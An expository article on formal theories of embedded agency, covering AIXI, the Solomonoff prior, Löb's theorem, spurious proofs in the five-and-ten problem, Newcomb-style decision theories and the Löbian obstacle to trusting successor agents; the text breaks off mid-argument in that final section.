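# Formal theories of agency for embedded and self-referential agents

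## Agents that are part of the world they model

An embedded agent is an agent that is part of the environment it models and acts on. "Agent" here means anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, so people and robots are embedded agents. The standard theories of rational choice and learning instead describe a dualistic agent, which is outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. For many purposes this difference doesn't matter. A chess program, for example, can ignore the fact that its processor is in the same universe as the board. But when an agent has to predict its own computation as well, several assumptions behind the standard theories are false, and in some cases contradictory.

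### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The clearest specimen of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence with no limit on its computing power. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

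The agent and the environment take turns in cycles numbered from 1 to $m$, the agent's lifetime. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$.

The rest of the formula is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI treats every program $q$ as a candidate for its unknown environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and a sequence of actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that $q$ would produce. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches what AIXI has seen so far plus one possible continuation. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima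 form a plan by averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the action with the best average, for every remaining cycle in order. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 3 bits long and the other 5, and AIXI has one action left to take. The programs have weights 1/8 and 1/32. The short program gives a reward of 1 for pressing left, the long one gives a reward of 3 for pressing right, and neither rewards anything else. The weighted reward is 4/32 for left and 3/32 for right, so AIXI presses left. If the long program gave a reward of 5 instead, AIXI would press right, even though that program is less likely to be the true one.

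The weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. If coin flips supply the universal machine's input, a particular 10-bit program turns up with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and the prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. A string of a million zeros has a relatively high probability because a short program prints it. A typical random string of the same length has almost none, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a predictor using this prior makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ errors on data from a computable source, where $E$ is the number of errors made by a predictor that knew the source from the start.

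None of this requires AIXI to locate itself inside $q$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy, the rule that turns histories into actions, is fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given button. He never has to think about himself. Emmy is a robot acting in the real world. Her situation differs from his in four ways, each of which breaks an assumption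 that Alexei can rely on.

Alexei treats the world as a function from button presses to results, so he can choose by trying out inputs in his head and keeping the best one. Emmy is part of her environment and has no fixed input and output channels, so her action is one more fact about that environment. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for another to have been better, and the $\arg\max$ in Hutter's formula has no function to maximize. If a second robot runs the same code, it is also unclear whether her decision settles one robot's move or both.

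Emmy is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete description of even one possible world. Bayesian learning starts with a full list of such descriptions and eliminates those that observation contradicts.

Emmy, the embedded agent, can reason about herself and rewrite her own reasoning. Alexei optimises only the game he plays, not his own brain, and Hutter's formula stays the same in every cycle. Emmy needs grounds for expecting her rewritten self to pursue the same ends, and a theory that assumes a fixed decision rule doesn't provide them.

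Finally, Emmy is made of parts, and those parts are made of the same material as everything around her. The usual theory treats the agent as an indivisible unit with a single goal. But an accident can damage one of Emmy's parts, and a subroutine that she sets up to search for solutions may itself become an optimiser with a different goal.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four problems as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. Her input and output channels blur because the world is much bigger than she is and has room for copies of her.

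Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI idealises away the fact that an agent is part of the world it models. They accept that every theory idealises and that nobody meant to run AIXI, and they do not ask for a theory that runs on a real computer. They want to understand how Emmy works in the way they feel they understand how Alexei works. We can learn from AIXI about an agent that does roughly Bayesian updating over a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but Emmy also faces difficulties that are not a matter of approximating this ideal.

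Formal work on the problem is fairly recent. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) gave the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes. One of their illustrations is a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, that must keep its "heart" intact against patterns drifting in from outside. Demski and Garrabrant object that this measure still relies on a designer who surveys reality from outside and picks the agent to put in. In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, released a technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed reliable agent design and error-tolerant agent design as separate problems. They also asked what replaces Solomonoff's method for an agent "embedded within and computed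 by" its universe, and which environments contain a given algorithm at all. Demski and Garrabrant, both at MIRI, first released their survey in 2018 and revised it substantially in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a universal embedded agent using reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device.

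### Realizability

A learner satisfies realizability if its prior gives positive weight to the true environment. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth". The condition looks mild for AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable environment, but it looks impossible to satisfy for an agent too small to hold one full hypothesis.

A Bayesian learner may never settle on one belief if all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, seven more heads than tails makes them 128 to 1. Over a long enough run, heads and tails will each repeatedly take a lead of more than seven, so the learner will keep switching between near-certainty in one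 false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

If a hypothesis starts with weight $w$, Bayesian prediction never falls more than $\log(1/w)$ behind it in total log loss, even if no hypothesis is true. For a starting weight of 1/8, the shortfall is at most 3 bits. This guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true, probabilities may be miscalibrated, estimates of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and attempts to identify causes may fail. The known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to predicts, all assume realizability.

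### Levels of computability

A function is computable if some program, given any input, prints the function's value and stops. For example, a program can check whether a number such as 91 is prime. A function $f$ is limit computable if some program $\phi$ produces an endless sequence of guesses $\phi(x,1), \phi(x,2), \ldots$ that converges to $f(x)$. There may be no known bound on when the guesses settle. The usual example is whether a given program ever halts. An algorithm can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guesses change at most once and end up correct, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final.

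Lower semicomputable functions, which one can approximate from below, lie between these levels. The Solomonoff prior is one of them. One can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and, each time one prints the string in question, adding its weight to a running total that never falls. Predicting the next symbol requires a ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall, so the predictions are only limit computable.

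Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot even approximate one that isn't. Hutter had described AIXI with a finite lifetime as limit computable, but later results establish this only for a nearly optimal version and leave the exactly optimal one undecided. With an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value, AIXI is not limit computable, even if its actions need only be nearly optimal. Under a different, recursive definition of value, the nearly optimal version is limit computable. Ties are part of the difficulty, because when two actions have exactly the same value, the estimate of which is better can keep switching forever.

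Whether an agent can be embedded in the worlds it models depends on how its level of computability compares with theirs. AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, but Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI itself is higher in the computability hierarchy. AIXI is therefore outside the class of things it considers possible, and a world containing AIXI need not be in that class either.

### Why no agent holds an exact model of its own world

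Demski and Garrabrant say informally that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. A counting argument makes this precise. Suppose the agent's memory is $n$ bits of a world that has $N$ bits, with $N > n$. The memory has $2^n$ possible states and the world has $2^N$. However the agent encodes the world, each memory state can represent only one exact world state, so the agent's model is right in at most $2^n$ of the $2^N$ cases. With 3 bits of memory in a 10-bit world, the model is right in at most 8 of 1,024 cases.

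This argument has a gap, because real worlds have regularities and a short description may specify a very large object. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the laws of physics and the initial conditions exactly. Such an agent might still be able to work out only a small part of what follows from them.

That short description would not have to contain an endless series of copies of itself, even though it describes an agent whose memory contains it. A trick known as quining lets a program obtain its own complete source code without containing a second copy of everything. The same trick works in this English instruction: *write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who carries it out produces the instruction itself.

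An agent can describe itself exactly, but a diagonal argument shows that it cannot always predict itself. Suppose a program, Predict, takes the source code of any program with output 0 or 1 and always returns the correct output in finite time. Then someone could write another program, Contrary, which obtains its own source code by quining, runs Predict on it, and outputs the other digit. Predict would be wrong about Contrary, so no such program as Predict exists. Similarly, if Emmy forecasts her next action and then does the opposite, her forecast will be wrong no matter how much memory or speed she has.

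Orseau and Ring use a similar construction against agents in general. Once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent does as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. These arguments only rule out a predictor or an agent that succeeds in every world containing it. An embedded agent may still predict well in a world that does not react to the forecast, or that reacts in a way that helps the forecast come true.

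### Fixed points

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial case with a mapmaker who must map the final route of a road still under construction, when the construction crew will read the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If $f(x)$ is the road that results from publishing map $x$, an accurate map is a fixed point of $f$, meaning that $f(x) = x$. If there are only two possible routes and the crew always builds the one not shown on the map, $f$ has no fixed point.

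The map can instead give a probability. You announce a chance $p$ that the road goes north, and the crew responds by going north with probability $1-p$. The announcement is accurate when $p = 1-p$, which gives $p = 1/2$. This is an instance of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which in one dimension says that every continuous function from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point, because its graph starts on or above the diagonal line $y = x$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. Kakutani's theorem extends the result to responses that jump, provided the response at the jump can take any value in between. For example, if the crew goes north for certain when $p$ is below 1/2 and south for certain when $p$ is above it, an accurate announcement exists only if the crew can toss a coin at exactly 1/2.

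Such a theorem guarantees that at least one self-consistent forecast exists, but it gives no quick way to find one and doesn't guarantee that there is only one or that it is good. If the crew builds whatever the map shows, then $f(p) = p$ and every forecast comes true, including forecasts of bad roads.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

Logic has fixed points of its own. Take a formal system $T$ strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for the arithmetical sentence which states that P has a proof in $T$. The diagonal lemma supplies, for any property that $T$ can express, a sentence that $T$ proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Gödel's sentence amounts to "I have no proof", and if $T$ is consistent it has none. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, "I have a proof". Martin Löb's answer of 1955 was that it does have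 one, and the reason is a general theorem:

If $T$ proves □P → P, then $T$ proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves that a proof of P would make P true, then $T$ proves P. The lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* derive the theorem from the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, where □A means that A is provable in $T$. First, if $T$ proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof. Second, $T$ proves that provable sentences obey modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). Third, $T$ proves □A → □□A.

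1. Use the diagonal lemma to build a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → P: "if I have a proof, then P".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then □S → P has one too, because it is equivalent to S. So does □S, by the third fact. By modus ponens, P has a proof. All of this goes through inside $T$, which therefore proves □S → □P.
3. By assumption $T$ proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P.
4. But that is just what S amounts to. So $T$ proves S, hence also □S, and hence P.

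By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove □P → P only if it also proves P. This is surprising because □P → P says only that P is true if $T$ proves it, and one would expect a sound system to prove that for every P. When P is 0 = 1, □P → P states that $T$ is consistent, so a consistent $T$ cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* explains that if a sentence refers to itself only inside a □, one can find an equivalent sentence with no self-reference. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to "$T$ is consistent", and Henkin's is equivalent to a tautology.

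The same self-reference matters for agents because it appears when an algorithm "considers its own output as part of the universe", as Patrick LaVictoire puts it in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Consider a program that searches through every proof in $T$ and prints 1 as soon as it finds a proof that it prints 1. $T$ can prove from the code that if such a proof exists, the search will find it and the program will print 1. This is □P → P, where P is the sentence "this program prints 1". By Löb's theorem, $T$ therefore proves P, so the program prints 1, even though nothing in the code seems to settle whether it ever prints anything.

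## Counterfactuals about one's own action

An embedded agent takes only one action, so when it compares two, at least one of them never happens. If the agent is a deterministic program, that action is also logically impossible, because the same code with the same input always gives the same output. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow from such an impossibility, such as the program outputting B when it in fact outputs A. Löb's theorem, which made a program print 1 for no visible reason, can also lead an agent to accept a disastrous claim of this kind.

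### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write this as two programs, which can refer to each other's code by quining:

```
Universe U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

Agent A():
    until time runs out, look for a proof of any statement
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
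      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if one turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives whichever it takes. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof.

A Bayesian agent that knows its own code gets into trouble even sooner. Suppose it is certain that it won't take the $10. To work out what the $10 would pay, it has to condition on taking it:

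$$P(U=10\mid A=10)=\frac{P(U=10\text{ and }A=10)}{P(A=10)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

The value of the $10 is therefore undefined. The proof-searching agent avoids this division by using if-then statements instead of conditional probabilities. But in logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
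2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true too.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing except the code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them itself, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
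7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Because the search has a time limit, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The time limit also has to be long enough, since an agent that stops searching too early takes the $10 instead of the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion, that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10, is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and the agent never takes it because of the proof.

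### Repairs and their costs

A proof can only lead the agent above to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what the two actions pay, shortest proofs first, and takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, since it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But its choice depends on how simple the universe is. If U is replaced with an equivalent but more obscure program, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one, which bypasses the details of U, hardly changes in length, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

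Another repair, known as playing chicken, is to have the agent take any action it proves it will not take. Before comparing payoffs, it searches for a proof that it will not take the $10, and takes the $10 at once if it finds one. It does the same for the $5. If the system is sound, this rule prevents the spurious proof that if A() = 10, then U() = 0. The system can prove from U's code that if A() = 10, then U() = 10, so with the spurious proof it could also prove that A() is not 10. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

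This only works if the agent searches far enough through proofs about its action to find the combined proof. The rule also commits the agent to taking an action solely because it has proved it won't, and an environment can penalize that. In the Troll Bridge problem, for example, a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

No agent can be sure of its own hardware, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty removes the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. Even when uncertainty makes an agent's expectations well defined, they can be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be terrible, because it would be insane in that case. If this is why it always goes left, its reasoning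 is faulty.

In epsilon-exploration, the agent instead forces itself to try every action now and then, at moments it cannot predict, and learns from the results. This gives the agent real data, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee or punish a single random theft, so the applicant may not learn from it that a policy of stealing would lose it the job.

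### Newcomb's problem

The difficulty arises because the interviewer can predict the applicant. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever you choose.

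Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the main theories as variants of one formula. For an action $a$, with $s$ ranging over the possible states of the world and $V(a,s)$ the value of doing $a$ in state $s$, evidential decision theory (EDT) scores the action by

$$\mathrm{EDT}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,V(a,s)$$

Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so it scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both scores 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing scores higher whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

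Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces $P(s\mid a)$ with $P(s\,\|\,a)$, the probability that $s$ would hold if you did $a$. In Newcomb's problem, your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If $q$ is your probability that it contains the million, taking one box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q$ and taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q + 1,000$, so under CDT you take both whatever $q$ is.

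*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed FDT, in which you ask what would happen if your decision algorithm had a given output. The predictor's forecast also depends on that algorithm, so one-boxing scores $990,000 again. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you follow the policy you would have committed to before learning anything about the case.

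| Theory | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| Causal | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | Both |
| Functional | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| Updateless | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

EDT and FDT prescribe different actions in the Smoking Lesion case. Smoking is harmless here, but a brain lesion that some people are born with causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Under EDT you abstain, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Under CDT and FDT you smoke, because neither the act nor the algorithm that produces it caused the lesion.

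In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with the same decision procedure each choose whether to cooperate. David Lewis argued that this is a Newcomb problem, and *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates this with two robots. Each has a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box that contains $1,000,000 only if the other robot leaves its own $1,000 behind. Leaving the $1,000 is cooperating and taking it is defecting. If the robots match 99% of the time, cooperating is worth $990,000 under EDT and FDT, and defecting is worth $11,000. With exact copies, the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Under CDT, each robot treats the other's move as fixed and defects to gain an extra $1,000. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives the functional argument for cooperating, that each agent is in effect choosing for both.

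### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

FDT and UDT agree in Newcomb's problem, where you choose before you learn anything about the prediction. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, you choose after learning something relevant, namely that the coin landed tails.

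An agent that chooses between individual acts refuses, because paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy as if the coin had not yet been tossed. Paying is then worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays, even though it knows that in this case it will get nothing back.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game with no mugger. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she hides low cards too, Bob can't tell which card she has, so he answers ½ and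 she always loses 25 cents.

Whether FDT covers such cases depends on the version. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) points out that people usually describe the theory as choosing an action given what the agent has seen, while Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses a policy first. Suppose 1,000 identical agents have serial numbers, and each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. Agents that follow CDT or EDT never volunteer and get nothing. Agents that choose a policy can settle on "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", which is worth about $999,000 to an agent that doesn't yet know its number. But 1,000 such policies are equally good, and the plan fails unless all the agents choose the same one. An agent that already knows it is number 1 would also prefer not to follow the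 theory.

Choosing a policy in advance also requires the agent to foresee every situation. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a deep problem for embedded agents, which must be able to think of possibilities they had not considered before.

### What functional decision theory has to suppose

In Kocurek's notation the functional formula is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(a)=\sum_s P\big(s\,\big\|\,\arg\max_x\delta(\Delta,x)=a\big)\,V(a,s)$$

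In causal decision theory (CDT), you evaluate an option $a$ by supposing that you do $a$. In functional decision theory (FDT), you instead suppose that your decision algorithm, a mathematical function that scores each option, gives $a$ the highest score. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, calls the underlying relation subjunctive dependence. For example, two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8 because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other.

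The output of $\delta$ is a mathematical fact, so if $\delta$ gives two-boxing the highest score, then "$\delta$ gives one-boxing the highest score" is as impossible as "7 × 8 is 57". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Levinstein and Soares accept that a full specification of FDT needs a nontrivial account of counterpossibles. Kocurek reports that Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. There are established methods for discovering what causes what, but no comparable method for discovering what depends on a mathematical fact.

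Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks this problem is smaller than both sides suppose. "The number of planets could have been seven" is true, although the number eight could not have been seven. Similarly, "my decision algorithm could have picked one box" may be about the particular function I run or about whichever algorithm I might have had. The particular function could not have given another answer. But the second reading (de dicto, in philosophers' terms) involves nothing impossible, because with a different algorithm I would have decided differently. The theory still gives the verdicts its advocates want in Newcomb's problem and Smoking Lesion.

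The two readings coincide only if the agent is certain that it would have had the same algorithm even if that algorithm had made another choice, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Almost no one meets this condition, because people don't know what algorithm they run. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might, and Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory with such agents in mind. Kocurek's solution is therefore least secure for these agents, which need it most.

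Kocurek argues that reasoning from the impossible need not be hopeless. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had objected that it breaks the laws of probability, because supposing that A and not-A are both true gives each probability 1, when their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that this confuses two meanings of "not". A theorist can apply the laws of probability using ordinary negation, and use a separate symbol for whatever the agent means by "not" while it entertains the supposition. On this view, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting some of the words used to state it, and the agent checks a counterpossible by looking at reinterpretations that make its antecedent true. This preserves the laws of probability but leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable, which Kocurek grants depends on context. Most of the problem therefore remains for an agent that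 needs one definite number for each action.

### Schwarz, MacAskill and the bomb

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also asks why FDT has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when "I am the kind of agent who chooses $a$" would suffice. But much of the disagreement is about which choice is rational in particular cases. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and you can see the million, taking both is certain to get you $1,000 more, and both EDT and CDT recommend it. FDT still recommends taking only one. Schwarz accepts that one-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers with $1,000, but he denies that this makes one-boxing rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent.

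In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill gave a higher-stakes case, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* reproduces. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a live bomb in it. A predictor put the bomb there if it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person alive and will never meet a predictor again, but under FDT you still take the box with the bomb.

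A policy of choosing Right always costs $100, while a policy of choosing Left does you no harm unless the predictor errs, which has a probability of $10^{-24}$. Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill argues that you can see the bomb, so the average over cases with no bomb shouldn't matter to you any more.

Many defenders find it natural to reply that a predictor this accurate may work by simulating you, so for all you know you are the simulation, and choosing Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, reports this reply without accepting it. The reply works only if the predictor's simulations have experiences like yours, which is not part of the case as described. Bentham's Bulldog also holds that decision theory is about which decisions are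 wise, and not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. One commenter called this defining your way to victory, and I think the commenter has found the crux. The arithmetic above favors Left if the question is which program to install before the boxes are filled, but it is irrelevant if the question is what to do once you can see the bomb.

MacAskill also objected that there may be no fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator works like ours but shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. It could be computing the same function in a different notation, or a different function. If which function it computes is a matter of convention, then so is whether your choice "controls" a predictor's forecast.

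### Taylor's argument that the counterfactuals do not exist

In October 2026 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, took the objection further in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026). She notes that Yudkowsky and Soares at one point describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and argues that it is both difficult and philosophical. Her own, stronger view is that FDT needs what she calls computational logical counterfactuals, that these do not exist, and that nobody can therefore adequately formalise the theory.

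Her argument starts from a mathematical theory $T$, such as ordinary arithmetic, that can describe Turing machines. She assumes that $T$ is consistent, and that whenever a machine halts or returns a given output, $T$ proves this. Ordinary arithmetic meets these conditions. A computational logical counterfactual supposes that some machine behaves differently from how it really does, for instance that it returns 10 when it actually returns 5.

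Under these assumptions, if the machine returns 5, $T$ proves that it does. Adding the supposition that it returns 10 therefore produces a contradiction, from which every sentence follows, including both "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". So "what would happen" cannot mean "what $T$ proves from the supposition". The agent needs some way to choose which of $T$'s theorems to give up. For example, suppose a program multiplies 7 by 8 and returns 1 because the result is even. To imagine it returning 0, we could give up 7 × 8 = 56, the evenness of 56, or the rules by which programs run. The choice matters because each option changes the outputs of a different set of other programs, which may include the predictor.

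One reply to objections of this kind is that every decision theory has the same problem. If physics is mathematical and deterministic, then supposing that you act differently contradicts the laws together with the initial conditions, so CDT needs impossible suppositions too. EDT runs into 0/0 whenever an agent can work out its own action. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the rival theories avoid the problem, but it doesn't supply the counterfactuals FDT needs. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to supply them by defining the operation of changing a logical fact. Its example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT is under-defined and proposes a well-defined variant meant to achieve the same ends. If such variants work, Taylor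 could be right about the original formula and they could still preserve FDT's verdicts.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Taylor criticised logical counterfactuals in 2020 and described two ways to do without them. One is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened had you acted differently. Before you act, you are uncertain what you will do, and you can use plain if-then statements to pick the action with the best guaranteed result. The agent in the five-and-ten problem reasons this way, so the approach is open to the same spurious proofs. It also makes it hard to judge anyone else's decision, because an observer with more computing power already knows which action the agent will take. For that observer, every if-then statement about the other actions is vacuously true.

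The alternative Taylor preferred in 2020 is policy-dependent source code. Imagine a robot that reads its source code, finds that it is program A, does X, and later asks what would have happened if it had done Y. Program A cannot do Y in that situation. So, Taylor argued, if the robot had done Y, it would have been running some other program, B, and would have seen B when it looked, which avoids a contradiction. In Kocurek's terms, she gives up Counterfactual Robustness even for agents that can read their own code. Her approach also avoids the five-and-ten trap, because a proof that program A takes the $5 implies nothing about a world in which the agent runs B.

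A drawback is that the imagined world also has a different past, since its programmers must have written B. A critic of the proposal illustrated the problem with a robot that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always pays $10, and going right, which pays $5. To evaluate going right, the robot has to imagine that it was built to go right despite everything it has learned. A world that produces such robots might be a strange one in which going right pays $100, and the robot would then go right in the actual world, where it pays only $5. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine a perfect optimiser choosing the worse option, and more natural to conclude that the robot isn't a perfect optimiser. She also said that the theory was not yet worked out.

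A planner might instead leave itself out of its model. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a customer sues a delivery robot that guaranteed the shortest route but took an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer simulates the pizza's path across a map of the asteroids after launch, leaving out the station and its staff, and finds a route that takes 15 minutes. The robot objects that an accurate simulation must include the whole station, robot included, and that such a simulation would never contain a launch the robot wasn't programmed to make. The judge sides with the customer. Causal models handle actions the way the customer's simulation does, by setting the action from outside and working out its effects.

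This is enough for the pizza example, because nothing along the route depends on how the robot thinks. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other robot's move depends on the program they share, so the modeller has to decide whether to set one robot's move from outside or the program's output. If you set only one robot's move, the other's doesn't change, and defecting pays $1,000 more, as Lewis held. If you set the program's output, both moves change together and cooperating pays more. transhumanist_atom_understander sides with cooperation but observes that no ordinary fact could settle the dispute with Lewis, because both sides can know everything the two robots actually do and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

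## Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents has to decide whether to rely on a reasoner whose choices it can't predict. You can't foresee every move of a stronger chess player, because then you would play just as well, but you can be confident that the stronger player will beat you. Researchers call this kind of judgement Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is hard to write characters smarter than their author.

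In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions to keep those properties, which then repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Causal decision theory does not tile, because an agent that follows it would want to turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast.

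### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the result will be safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which would use the same system and follow the same rule. B seems exactly as trustworthy as A, but A cannot prove that building it is safe:

1. Let b be the sentence "B takes this action", for some action open to B, and let S be "the result is safe".
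2. A can read B's code, so it can prove that B acts only on proofs: b → □(b → S).
3. To approve B, A needs b → S.
4. It could get there if $T$ proved that this particular proof would be right: □(b → S) → (b → S).
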